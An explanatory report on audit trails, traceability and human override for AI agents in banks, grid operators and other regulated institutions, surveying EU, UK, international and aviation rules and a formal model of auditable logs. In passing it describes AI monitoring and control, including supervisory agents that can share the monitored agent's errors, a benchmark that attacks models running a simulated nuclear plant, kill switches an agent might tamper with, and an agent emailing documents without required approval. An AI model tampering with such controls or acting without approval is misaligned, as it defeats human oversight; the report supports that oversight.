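# Audit trails, traceability and human override for autonomous AI systems in regulated institutions

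## The systems, the institutions and the basic terms

Audit trails, traceability and human override help keep an autonomous AI system accountable to the people who run it and to the authorities that supervise them. An audit trail is the stored, ordered record of what the system did, on what inputs, under which rules and with whose approval. Traceability is the ability to follow an outcome back through the steps, data, software versions and people that produced it. An override is a human act that blocks, stops, reverses or replaces an action by the system. All three matter most in regulated institutions, such as banks, grid operators, hospitals and public agencies, which must answer to a supervisor for how they make decisions. Some of these institutions have begun to let AI systems act inside their software as well as give advice.

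### How an agent acts

A large language model by itself only produces text. An agent is an AI system, usually built around such a model, that chooses and carries out actions through software tools, such as a database query, a payment form or an engineering calculation. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of the documentation for its Claude models, describes a loop in which the model "never runs anything on its own." The developer specifies which operations exist and what inputs each one takes. The model outputs a structured request for one of them, ordinary software runs it, and the result goes back into the conversation. The model then either makes another request or writes its answer.

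Everything an agent does to the world passes through software that somebody can inspect and change. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, call this software the harness. It holds the credentials, keeps the logs, and can refuse or delay a request. It does not always belong to the institution, though. Anthropic's *Tool use with Claude* separates client tools, which run in the deploying organisation's own application, from server tools such as web search, which run on the provider's machines. A bank can log its use of client tools in as much detail as it likes, but its records of server tools depend partly on what the provider keeps and shares.

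An engineer at a transmission system operator, the company that runs a high-voltage grid, might ask an assistant built on a large language model what would happen if a certain transmission line failed tomorrow evening. The model selects a tool for contingency analysis, the standard study of how a grid copes with the loss of a component, and enters the line and the hour. The tool runs on a digital twin, a simulation of the grid that is kept up to date with incoming measurements. It removes the line from the simulated network, recalculates how power would flow through the rest, and returns the loadings and voltages. The model summarises the result and, if a neighbouring line would exceed its limit, offers to send a warning to the grid operator across the border. Mylonas, Foti and Varvarigos (2026), in *A Governance-Aware Large Language Model Orchestrated Agentic Digital Twin*, built and tested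 an assistant of roughly this kind on a twin of the Greek transmission network.

Until that offer, nothing outside the software has changed. Once sent, the warning is a side effect, meaning a change that an action makes outside the agent, such as a payment or a switched line. Most of the controls described below apply to side effects, not to reading or calculating.

### What a supervisor may ask

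Unlike a private user, who can try again after a bad answer, a regulated institution may have to explain the answer to somebody who can demand a remedy. Shi and DiFranzo use accountability in this sense, to mean that an actor answers to a forum that can question it, judge it and require correction. A log can serve as evidence in that procedure, but even excellent logs do not make an organisation accountable if there is no such forum.

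The institution also cannot pass the responsibility to the software. In May 2026 the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which brings together the world's securities regulators, issued a supervisory toolkit for AI in capital markets. Regulation Tomorrow's *IOSCO final report Supervisory Toolkit for AI use in Capital Markets* (2026) describes it as non-binding and covering both agents and older kinds of AI. According to a legal bulletin on Mondaq, the toolkit treats firms as responsible for their products and services whether or not they use AI to provide them.

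In practice, this mostly means finding old facts. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose mortgage assistant steers a customer to an unsuitable product. The complaint arrives months after launch. To investigate, the bank needs to know which version of the model was serving customers that day, which prompt templates and settings it used, who had approved the deployment, and whether anyone had applied an emergency fix. In many organisations, they write, those facts are scattered across configuration files, experiment trackers and email threads. In their hospital example, where an assistant drafts visit notes, the hospital also needs to know how often clinicians accepted the draft with hardly an edit.

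Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, reduce the auditor's task to five questions: what happened, in what context, whether it complied with policy, who was responsible, and whether the evidence deserves trust. For the line-failure request, a regulator who arrives a year later might want to know:

- Which line and which hour did the software use, and were they the ones the engineer meant?
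- Which version of the model was in service, with what instructions and which tools?
- What state of the grid did the simulation start from? Which switches were open, which demand and wind forecasts did it use, and how old was the latest measurement?
- Did the calculation finish properly, and did the engineer see the same numbers that it produced?
- Had there been earlier attempts, such as a call that failed or an action that the software refused?
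- Did the warning go out? Who approved it, and what was on that person's screen at the time?
- Which rules applied that evening, and did the run comply with them?
- Could the engineer have stopped the assistant, and did anyone try?
- How can the operator show that nobody has altered the record since?

Several parties may hold the answers: the model's provider, the vendor of the twin, a forecasting service and the operator. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (2026) summarises the argument of Singh, Cobbe and Norval, who call the tracing of inputs and effects across the boundaries between such parties "decision provenance". They contrast it with approaches that examine only the algorithm.

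### Terms for the record

Ojewale and colleagues require an audit trail to list events in order, to be tamper-evident, so that later changes show, and to record human decisions such as approvals and waivers alongside the technical data. A model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities and limits, differs from an audit trail because it describes the model only at the time of release. Developers' own experiment logs are continuous and often very detailed, but they usually omit who approved a change and why.

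Definitions of traceability vary in scope. The software engineering standard ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207, as quoted in Azarang's *From Traceability to Justifiability* (2026), defines it as the degree to which one can establish relationships between items such as requirements, system elements and tests. The definition from the US standards agency NIST is closer to a regulator's needs and requires that one can trace a security-relevant action to the entity on whose behalf it was taken. Kroll's *Outlining Traceability* (2021) gives the broadest definition of the three, which includes how and why the system was built.

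Provenance is a narrower term for the recorded origin of a value or document, and it does not guarantee that the value is right. The wind forecast in the line study may have flawless provenance, with a known supplier and time of issue, and still be wrong by half. Azarang adds justifiability, which is whether the evidence available at the time was enough to warrant the decision. He writes about the release of new AI software, but the distinction also applies to the engineer's warning, because a complete trace of how it came to be sent does not show whether there were grounds to send it.

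A system is auditable if it leaves enough trustworthy evidence for an outsider to establish what happened, whether it was allowed and who was responsible. Nian and colleagues treat auditability as the condition that makes accountability possible, and auditing as reconstructing events from the evidence. A system can keep a long audit trail and still not be auditable, for instance if the trail omits approvals or an administrator can edit it unnoticed.

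Audit trails differ from ordinary monitoring, which is meant for the staff on shift. A dashboard helps them notice that something is slow, costly or broken, and they can fill gaps from memory or by asking a colleague. An outside auditor a year later can do neither. Audit trails also differ from interpretability research, which aims to explain a model's internals. Even if researchers could show exactly which computations led the model to pick the contingency tool, that would not reveal that the twin was still running on yesterday's switch positions. A good audit trail would reveal this without anyone having to examine the model's internals.

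### Terms for control

An enforcement layer is software with fixed rules that stands between the model and its tools and can block an action. Mylonas and colleagues compare theirs to a reference monitor, the computer-security term for a checkpoint that every access request must pass. Because the layer treats the model's output as data to check, persuasive wording does not help a forbidden request get through. An approval gate is a point where an action waits until an authorised person consents. The two often work together. The layer lets a harmless calculation through, blocks a tool that is not on its list, and holds the warning to the neighbouring operator until the engineer decides whether to send it.

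Fixed rules work poorly for questions of meaning, such as whether a draft email reveals confidential information. Some designs therefore add a supervisory agent, an AI model that monitors other agents and flags, blocks or escalates their actions. The supervisory agent can make the same mistakes as the agent it monitors, especially if both run on the same model or receive the same faulty data. Shi and DiFranzo point to the extreme case, in which the system that acted also generates the explanation and the check that justify the action.

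In this report, an override is always an action by a person. An engineer overrides the assistant by rejecting the warning at the gate, halting the assistant halfway or sending a correction afterwards. A refusal by the enforcement layer is an automatic block. How much an override can achieve depends on when it happens. The engineer can delete a draft with no lasting effect, but once the neighbour has read a message and acted on it, the engineer can only try to repair the consequences. The audit trail should record overrides as well as the agent's own actions, because the person who steps in can also be mistaken.

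### Four levels of human involvement

The IOSCO toolkit sorts AI systems by what a human must do before an output takes effect. The definitions below follow the Mondaq bulletin, and the examples are illustrative.

| Level | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Human in control | The system cannot act on its output; a person uses it or ignores it | The engineer reads the line-failure study and decides what to do |
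| Human in the loop | The system acts only if a person approves | The assistant drafts the warning and sends it once the engineer consents |
| Human on the loop | The system acts unless a person disapproves | A bank's agent freezes a suspicious card after ten minutes unless a fraud analyst objects |
| Human out of the loop | The system acts without human involvement | A trading firm's agent revises its price quotes all day, and nobody reviews the changes |

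The middle two levels sound alike but differ most when nobody is paying attention. The warning stays in draft if the engineer has left the desk, while the card freezes even if the fraud analyst is away. One system can also operate at several levels, as the grid assistant does, so a list of its tools with the rule for each is more informative than one label for the whole product.

The levels describe how oversight is arranged, not how well it works, so an engineer who approves every warning without reading it is still formally in the loop. The bulletin reports that the toolkit warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated recommendation with less checking than it deserves.

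### When the agent works through a simulator

An agent is simulator-coupled when a simulator computes, tests or carries out its decisions. In the line-failure request, the model chooses the tool, provides the inputs and words the answer, while the simulator, here the twin, computes the numbers. GridMind, one of the earlier systems that Mylonas and colleagues review, connects language-model agents to power-flow solvers in this way. These solvers are deterministic, meaning that identical inputs and settings give identical outputs, but Mylonas and colleagues note that the inputs can still be uncertain.

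A simulator can also test an action before anyone takes it. If the assistant proposed opening a switch to relieve the overloaded line, the engineer could first try the change on the digital twin. eGridGPT, another system in the same review, uses a digital twin to validate its model's outputs. When an engineer approves an action based partly on such a test, an auditor needs records of both the test and the switching.

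In the remaining form, the agent acts on a simulator instead of the real world. NRT-Bench has language models operate a simulated nuclear plant and attacks them to test how well they resist. The agent's commands change nothing outside the simulation, so a failed override there harms nobody. The record documents the agent's conduct in a simulated plant, and showing how far that conduct carries over to a real plant requires separate evidence.

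It also matters how closely the agent, the twin and the physical system are connected. *Agentic Digital Twins* (Burr, Enzer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a twin that an outside agent only queries from one with an agent inside it, which adjusts both the simulation and its interventions in the real system. It also distinguishes loose coupling, where information passes at intervals or on demand through explicit channels, from tight coupling, where data flow continuously in both directions. The engineer's request is the easy case on both counts, because an outside agent makes a single query. In a tightly coupled system with an agent inside the twin, it is harder to tell where one decision ends and the next begins, and therefore where to put a gate.

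Even in the easy case, the regulator may have no real event against which to check the prediction. The line the engineer asked about may have stayed up, or the control room may have rearranged generation because of the answer. The regulator can then only use replay, which means running a recorded episode again from its stored inputs and state to see whether it gives the same result.

### Where the demands came from

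The demand for checkable records is older than AI. Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020), in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, recount that when companies first automated their accounting in the 1950s, auditors worked "around the computer" with manual procedures. Scandal and new law in the 1970s pushed companies to build controls into the systems, and auditors had to start examining the systems directly. Raji and colleagues borrowed the practice of tracing a design back to its requirements from aerospace, and the design history file, which documents each stage of development, from medical devices. They proposed that companies audit their AI internally before launch, because outsiders often see only a model's outputs. A year later, Kroll derived software requirements from the many policy documents that called for traceability. Both works looked mainly at how organisations build and govern systems,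 but agents have recently shifted attention to individual runs. Nian and colleagues fault the audit trail of Ojewale and colleagues for covering events such as fine-tuning and deployment but leaving out tool calls, retries and delegation between agents. Supervisors are still collecting information. The Central Bank of Ireland's *Publication of IOSCO AI Supervisory Toolkit and Industry Practices Review survey* (2026) announced that IOSCO would next review how firms handle governance, disclosure and recordkeeping for AI.

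The evidence on these mechanisms varies widely in kind and strength. Laws and official guidance establish what institutions must or should do, but not whether it works. Theory can show that a record lacking some item could never be used to answer a given question. Prototypes and simulator studies test mechanisms under conditions their builders chose, while experiments with people examine whether reviewers notice wrong recommendations at all. Measurements of deployed systems show what organisations log when no researcher has designed the log. Incident reports are the rarest evidence and in some ways the most informative, because the investigators had to rely on whatever records existed.

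## What laws, regulators and governance frameworks require

Most official texts on autonomous AI require an institution to keep records and give somebody the power to intervene, but few list what the records must contain. They also differ in legal force. The European Union's AI Act is a statute enforceable by fines. Financial supervisors mostly publish guidance on how existing duties apply to AI, and agencies such as NIST publish voluntary frameworks. Older safety rules, such as those for flight recorders, are far more exact, but they were written for machines with a fixed set of functions.

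### Which systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act's main duties apply to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU law already regulates for safety, such as many medical devices, or because its use is listed in Annex III of the Act. The listed uses include scoring people's creditworthiness, deciding who is eligible for public benefits, and acting as a safety component in the supply of electricity, gas or water.

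Several of the agents described so far probably fall outside the high-risk class. The list's entry on creditworthiness exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so it does not cover the bank's card-freezing agent, and no entry covers a trading firm's price quotes. The grid assistant is harder to classify, because an AI system that disconnects a line to protect equipment looks like a safety component, while one that answers an engineer's questions may not be. Even a listed system can fall outside the high-risk class if it only does preparatory work and does not materially influence a decision, but its provider must document that assessment.

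The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, and the deployer, which uses it. A bank that builds and uses its own credit-scoring agent is both a provider and a deployer.

### What the logs must contain

Article 12 requires that a high-risk system can automatically record events throughout its lifetime. These must include events relevant to identifying situations in which the system may become dangerous or change substantially, helping the provider monitor it after release, and helping the deployer monitor it in use. The provider has to work out which fields to record for these purposes. Article 12 does not mention model versions, failed tool calls, human approvals or protection against later tampering. Ojewale and colleagues read the article as a way for regulators to verify that a system operated within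 its intended purpose, but see a gap between such high-level requirements and logging that could demonstrate this.

Only for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, does Article 12 list minimum fields:

- the date and time at which each use started and ended
- the reference database against which the system checked its input
- the input data that led to a match
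- the identity of the people who verified the result

The last field supports a rule in Article 14 that, with some exceptions for policing and border control, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. The minimum log includes the input only for searches that produced a match, so an auditor could use it to investigate a false match but not to find people the system missed.

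Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the automatic logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that financial law already requires. Providers must keep the technical documentation for ten years. If six months counted as suitable for a grid assistant, the logs of the line-failure request could lawfully be deleted before a regulator investigated it a year later. The regulator could still use the technical documentation to learn how the assistant was designed, but might have no log of what it did in that run.

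The words "under their control" also matter when an agent uses tools on someone else's machines. Article 25 requires the provider to agree in writing with its suppliers on the information and technical access they will give it, but exempts many free and open-source components. After a serious incident, Article 73 requires the provider to inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes.

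### What an overseer must be able to do

Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. In proportion to the circumstances, the people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
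- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

Article 26 adds that the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The deployer must also monitor the system and suspend its use if it has reason to think the system presents a risk.

Article 14 ties human oversight to the system's risk, autonomy and context. Apart from the two-person rule for biometric matches, it does not require a person to approve each action, which could allow a system to act unless somebody objects. The power to reverse an output, such as a warning, is of little use once the neighbouring operator has acted on it. A stop button needs careful design because halting an agent in the middle of a switching sequence could leave the grid in a worse state than finishing or undoing the sequence. Article 14 requires the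 provider to ensure that the system can stop in a "safe state", but does not specify how.

The provision on automation bias is the weakest of the five in Article 14. A provider can respond with a warning in the manual or a training course, and the article sets no test of whether overseers then catch more errors.

### Dates and technical standards

The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026. According to GOLDAi's response to *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, on 29 June 2026 the Council of the European Union gave final approval to a delay. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Until then, these articles are mainly a specification for systems that institutions are buying or building now.

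Technical standards are supposed to supply the missing detail. The European Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on record-keeping and human oversight, among other subjects. Once the EU has published a reference to such a standard, a system that follows it is legally presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. The European standard prEN 18229-1, which covers logging, transparency and human oversight, and the international standard ISO/IEC 24970, which covers only logging, were both still drafts at the end of 2025. The lack of finished standards was one of the Commission's reasons for proposing the delay.

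### Financial supervisors

The United Kingdom has no equivalent of Article 12 for AI in finance. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms, applies its existing rules instead. The FCA's *AI in financial services* (2026), published on 19 October, collects examples of good and poor practice from the regulator's supervision, contact with industry and testing programmes. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026), it contains 20 short case studies, creates no new requirements, and covers AI that a firm builds, buys or receives inside another product. The firms the FCA presents as good examples define in advance who oversees a system and what triggers escalation.

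National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services* describes poor practices that the FCA found in its dealings with firms. Some firms deployed AI tools before deciding how to govern them, so when risks emerged, staff had no clear way to escalate problems or challenge decisions. Others had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in auditability and documentation. Some relied on vendors' assurances without testing them. The findings do not show how common these failings are.

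A month later, the FCA addressed agents in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which is aimed at technology providers and social media platforms as well as financial firms. Its central expectation, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*, is that a firm must demonstrate that it understands how autonomous its systems are, what risks they create, and which controls can manage those risks "in real time and in stress situations". Senior managers must take reasonable steps to understand and oversee the risks in their areas, and the firm stays responsible even if a third party supplies the agent. Mondaq's *UK FCA Guidance On AI In Financial Services* (2026), which discusses the October publication, adds that a firm should be able to explain who oversees its models day to day and who is ultimately accountable for deploying them.

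The FCA also expects firms to prepare for their customers' own AI agents. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a firm must work out whether it is dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. A bank that accepts a payment from such an agent will need evidence of the customer's permission as well as a log of the payment.

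Incident reports will provide another kind of record. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) says the FCA has confirmed that its major-incident reporting rules will extend to significant AI failures and near-misses. Near-misses can easily go unrecorded, since a reviewer who rejects a bad payment may leave only a cancelled request. The FCA is also planning a framework for agentic finance that will cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026).

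IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, includes recordkeeping in its supervisory toolkit as a subject on which regulators may question a firm. Mondaq's bulletin on the toolkit also lists questions that go further than whether a human is in the loop: whether the overseers have the necessary abilities, whether they know the system's design and limits, and whether anybody is accountable for the quality of oversight.

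Singapore has two documents relevant to AI agents in finance. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the central bank and financial regulator, consulted on AI risk guidelines that would have firms keep an inventory of their AI uses and assess how material each one is. MAS guidelines are not law, but how well a firm follows them can affect the regulator's view of its risk. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter in The Business Times by an executive of the database company MongoDB, says the guidelines call for controls in proportion to risk. It says a companion document, the Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework, gives more detailed guidance on how institutions can authorise an agent's actions, record them and escalate them to a person.

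The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators across the major economies, consulted in 2026 on twelve sound practices for adopting AI. The tenth concerns human oversight. According to GOLDAi, the FSB acknowledges in its report that people cannot monitor AI agents' decisions in real time at scale, that effective monitoring may need another AI, and that an institution may be unable to repair the effects of an agent's mistake.

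The United States currently has the least specific guidance for agents in banking. Sprung's paper describes revised guidance on model risk that the three federal banking agencies issued on 17 April 2026. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and changing quickly, and leaves banks to choose controls under their general risk management duties. The guidance also excludes deterministic, rule-based processes from its definition of a model. It therefore covers neither the language model at the centre of an agent nor the enforcement layer around it, though it may still cover a conventional statistical component in the same system, such as a fraud score. The agencies plan to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. In the meantime, banks can use the Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary set of 230 control objectives with examples of evidence.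 Sprung describes the framework as industry-led and released by the US Treasury in February.

### Frameworks for all sectors

Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) publishes a voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI. It recommends that organisations set checkpoints where an agent must wait for human approval, triggered by high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, or limits set by the user. It also recommends giving agents their own identities, so that an organisation can track what each agent did and who is accountable for it. In a case study on OpenClaw, a widely used open-source agent, IMDA recommends running the kill switch on separate infrastructure that the agent cannot tamper with.

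NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, published in 2023 and also voluntary, is broader and less concrete. It recommends that organisations define, assess and document their processes for human oversight. It also recommends mechanisms, with assigned responsibilities, to supersede, disengage or deactivate a system whose results are inconsistent with its intended use. It does not prescribe what to log for each action.

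When several companies build and run an agent, somebody also has to divide the record-keeping among them. The developer is best placed to capture inputs, tool calls, parameters and results, because it writes the software that handles them. The deployer knows which rules apply, who may approve what, and how long to keep the logs, so it has to configure them and protect them from alteration. If agents hand tasks to one another, the organisation that runs the coordinating software has to link their logs. Otherwise nobody can trace a payment from request to effect, even if each company has a complete log of its own part.

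### A more exact model: flight recorders

Such rules can be precise in aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lists 88 parameters that a modern airliner's flight data recorder must capture. They include whether the autopilot is engaged, the pilots' control inputs and the resulting positions of the control surfaces. An investigator can therefore distinguish what the automation was doing, what the crew commanded and what the aircraft did. The equivalent for the grid assistant would be separate records of the model's proposal, the engineer's decision and the actual state of the line.

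The FAA's design standards for transport aircraft are similarly concrete about override. Each pilot must have a quick way to disengage the autopilot, a distinct warning must sound or appear when it disengages, and the autopilot must not create a hazard if the crew overpowers it by applying force to the controls. An agreed list of signals is possible because an autopilot works with a known set of instruments and control surfaces. A language-model agent can be given a new tool in an afternoon, so a fixed list of fields to log would soon be out of date. A power grid's physical equipment changes more slowly, so a list of switches, flows and voltages would be easier to maintain.

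The table compares the main instruments.

| Instrument | Binding? | What to record | What override must allow | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Automatic event logs; minimum fields only for remote biometric identification | Disregarding, overriding or reversing an output; stopping in a safe state | Provider designs the functions; deployer assigns overseers; each keeps the logs it controls |
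| FCA publications on AI and agents | No new rules; existing rules bind | No fixed list; the FCA criticises gaps in auditability and documentation | Escalation and challenge; control of risks in real time | The firm and its senior managers |
| IOSCO toolkit | No | Recordkeeping is a topic for supervisors' questions | Depends on the level of human involvement | The firm |
| MAS guidelines and runtime framework | No | Agents' actions | Escalation to human review | The financial institution |
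| US model-risk guidance | No; excludes generative and agentic AI | Nothing specific to agents | Nothing specific to agents | The bank, under general risk management |
| IMDA framework for agentic AI | No | Which agent acted and who answers for it | Approval at set checkpoints | The organisation that uses the agent |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | No | Oversight processes and responsibilities | Superseding, disengaging or deactivating the system | The organisation that adopts it |
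| FAA rules for airliners | Yes | 88 listed parameters | Quick disengagement; safe manual override | Manufacturer and airline |

### Review of outputs or accountability for rules

Article 14 gives a person power over individual outputs. Some argue instead that people should mainly be accountable for the rules and limits an agent acts within, because nobody can review everything it does.

Sprung makes the most developed case for this view. She distinguishes a model's recommendation from a determination, which is the institution's own decision that a particular action may go ahead. Under her proposal, the model may interpret a request and suggest a payment, but a separate layer checks the suggestion against the bank's policies, permissions and verified facts. The payment system executes only what that layer has authorised. Each determination leaves a record of who made the request, under what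 authority, which facts and policy version applied, the outcome, and whether a person intervened. People are then accountable chiefly for writing the rules, checking that the software encodes them correctly and handling the cases it escalates.

One advantage is that a committee can spend a week on a rule that will govern thousands of payments, while a reviewer checking individual payments may have seconds for each. Another is that auditors can rerun fixed rules on the stored facts and get the same answer, even if the language model would now word its suggestion differently. Sprung also cites a case study in the FSB's report in which an agent proposes fraud detection rules and the bank's analysts approve each one before it takes effect.

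Cost is another reason to use human review selectively. The letter in The Business Times cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75 per cent of the variable running costs of one banking customer-service agent, compared with 20 to 25 per cent for the model's computation. The letter proposes reserving human judgement for cases such as a suspected fraud, a rejected loan or a large transfer to a new counterparty, and letting an agent assemble documents within tight permissions.

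One reason to review outputs is that the rules may receive wrong facts. Suppose a rule allows the grid assistant to send a warning whenever the predicted load on a line exceeds its limit. If the twin is working from yesterday's switch positions, the rule can authorise a false warning even if its logic is sound. An engineer who knows that a switch moved this morning might catch the error. Sprung accepts that models will often help prepare the facts for a determination. She would require the system to validate those facts and record where they came from, but validation only tests for problems that somebody has anticipated.

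Individual review also matters to the people a decision affects. A loan applicant excluded by a rule because her source of income is unusual needs someone with the authority to reconsider her case, even if a committee approved the rule. Article 86 of the AI Act partly addresses this need by giving people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that rely on high-risk systems. Reviewing outputs can also reveal a bad rule, because a mistake in a rule repeats in every case the rule covers.

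Both authors have commercial interests in the subject. Sprung discloses that her company has prototyped parts of her architecture and that she has applied for a patent on aspects of it. She reports that a working implementation meets the paper's own requirements, but does not claim to compare it with other approaches. The letter's author works for a company that sells database software. These interests don't make the arguments wrong, but neither author provides evidence that institutions make fewer harmful mistakes when they move human oversight from outputs to rules.

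The practical disagreement is narrower than the two principles suggest. Sprung proposes her approach as an addition to human oversight, and the letter would keep people on consequential cases, so the remaining dispute is over how many outputs a person needs to see. The answer depends partly on whether reviewers have the time and information to disagree with the machine. Travers Smith's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), summarising the FCA-commissioned Mills Review of AI in retail finance, reports that existing governance rules are broadly adequate while a person remains the operator, collaborator or decision-maker, but that the difficulty grows once people only approve. Sprung likewise accepts human approval as a real control only if the reviewer has delegated authority, sees the relevant evidence, follows a defined process and leaves a record.

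It would be reasonable to write conditions into rules where software can check them reliably, and to involve a person where an action is hard to undo or depends on facts the software cannot see. IMDA's triggers come close to this. The Mills Review, as quoted by Freshfields (2026), treats permissions, monitoring, auditability and escalation as "the conditions that enable AI to be deployed in regulated environments". A legal duty cannot guarantee that reviewers will use their powers well. The FCA found firms with no clear route for challenging an AI system's decisions, even though UK senior managers were already responsible for controls in their areas.

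### What the rules require of a simulator

Article 12 does not mention simulators, and a conventional power-flow solver is probably not an AI system under the Act, because it follows equations and procedures that engineers have fixed. If the grid assistant did count as high-risk, its technical documentation would have to describe how it interacts with outside software such as the twin. The numbers the twin returns would be input data for the model, and the operator would have to ensure that input data under its control were relevant to the system's purpose.

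None of this expressly requires a record of the twin's state at the moment of the request. One provider might log only the tool call and the loadings it returned. Another might also store the twin's full starting state and the solver version. Both could argue they had recorded the relevant events, but only the second would let an auditor repeat the study. If another company supplies the twin, the provider may also need to secure access to this information in its supply agreement.

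The FAA regulates the flight simulators that airlines use to train pilots. The organisation responsible for a simulator must keep the results of the tests that qualified it, a record of modifications and a log of discrepancies. These records help show whether the simulator was a faithful substitute for the aircraft, but they were not meant for reconstructing a decision that an AI agent based on one simulated run.

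## Theory: what a record must contain to support an audit

The AI Act leaves providers to decide which events and fields to log, so they need some other basis for the choice. One approach starts from the conclusion an auditor will have to reach and works backwards to the evidence. Nian and colleagues develop it most fully. They write the result of a completed audit as a verdict with five parts:

V = (s, c, ν, r, σ)

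Here s is the action under audit, c is its context, and ν is the finding that the action complied with or violated a stated policy. The letter r is the component or chain of components and people responsible, and σ is the protection of the supporting record against alteration. If the record lacks any of the five, the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy.

### Five conditions and how each can fail

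For each part of the verdict, the record must meet a matching condition. The table applies these conditions to the line-failure request. A log can fail any one of them and still be sound in other respects.

| Part of the verdict | Condition | Example of failure | Measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action | Action recoverability | The log shows that a study ran, but not for which line or hour | Share of relevant actions with an entry; average share of the necessary fields in those entries |
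| Context | Lifecycle coverage | The log shows the warning, but not that the enforcement layer had blocked an earlier version | Share of phases that the log shows; total length of the missing phases |
| Compliance | Policy checkability | The log holds every tool call but no approvals | Share of rules that an auditor can decide; delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
| Responsibility | Responsibility attribution | The log names the tool and the assistant, but not the engineer | Share of actions with a complete chain of responsibility; average length of the chain an auditor can recover |
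| Integrity | Evidence integrity | An administrator can edit entries unnoticed | Level of protection, from 0 to 3; time needed to verify the record |

Suppose a run has five steps that matter to policy. A shift supervisor approves the study, a first attempt at the study fails, a second succeeds, the engineer approves the warning, and the assistant sends it. The log contains both study attempts and the sent warning but neither approval, so action coverage is 3/5, or 60 per cent. Suppose also that an auditor needs four fields to reconstruct each step. Both study entries lack one of these, the state of the digital twin, and the warning entry is complete, so record fidelity is the average of 3/4, 3/4 and 4/4, or about 83 per cent. The log covers two of the run's four phases (approval, study, approval, sending), so phase coverage is 50 per cent and two steps are missing. If no entry names the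 engineer, no action has a complete chain of responsibility.

The paired measures detect different faults. A log can cover every action but contain only tool names, which are not enough to reconstruct any of them. If one phase in ten is missing from a log, the number of missing steps may be as low as one or as high as a thousand.

Nian and colleagues define a run as auditable if the main measures reach thresholds chosen for the deployment, but they give no guidance on how high those thresholds should be. Coverage is also hard to measure in a working control room, because an auditor cannot count the actions missing from the log without comparing it with another record. A developer can calculate coverage in a test, where the tester knows everything that happened.

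A missing phase is similarly ambiguous. If the log shows no approval, perhaps nobody approved the study or the software failed to record the approval. Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but regard the problem as open. They do not formally prove that five conditions are enough, and they acknowledge that agents with physical effects may need more.

### When the record cannot settle a rule

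Nian and colleagues limit their formal results to structural policies, meaning rules that software can check, such as a requirement for prior approval. Checking a record L against such a rule π gives one of three results: complied, violated or undecidable (⊥). Their central proposition is that π(L) = ⊥ if a field that π needs is missing from the record of every step that could have supplied it.

To apply the rule "a line-outage study needs prior approval", an auditor needs to know which study ran, when it started, and whether and when somebody approved it. If the log records every tool call in full detail but no approval events, the auditor cannot conclude that the assistant complied, because nothing shows an approval, or that it violated the rule, because the supervisor may have approved the study by telephone or in another system. Logging more tool calls would not settle the question, and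 later analysis of the log cannot recover information that nobody recorded.

The proof takes one step, because the paper defines a rule as decidable only if the record supplies all the fields the rule needs. Nian and colleagues concede that this is "not a deep result", but it has a large practical consequence, because leaving one field out of the log's design can make a whole class of rules uncheckable. The definition is slightly too strict for proving violations. If the rule also required the approver to be a shift supervisor, a recorded refusal would prove a violation even if the log omitted everyone's rank. F is therefore best read as the set of fields an institution needs to prove that it complied.

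A log that cannot hold approvals differs from one that can but contains none for this study. In the second case, the absence may prove a violation, provided the log is complete. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) illustrates this with invented records from a firm whose agent emails documents. Before each email is sent, the firm's policy requires a person to approve a permission naming the recipient and the attachment. The agent logs its requests, an authorisation server logs permissions, and a mail gateway logs deliveries, all in separate records.

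For one email in the example, the only record of approval is a confirmation the user clicked in the agent's chat window. The authorisation server's log is complete for the period and contains no matching permission, so the email violated the policy. Another email also has no recorded permission, but the server's log for that hour was lost during a storage migration, so an auditor cannot determine whether that email violated the policy. The first email also shows that an approval record needs detail, because a click in a chat window does not establish what the person agreed to, just as an approval for "a study" would not show which line the supervisor had in mind.

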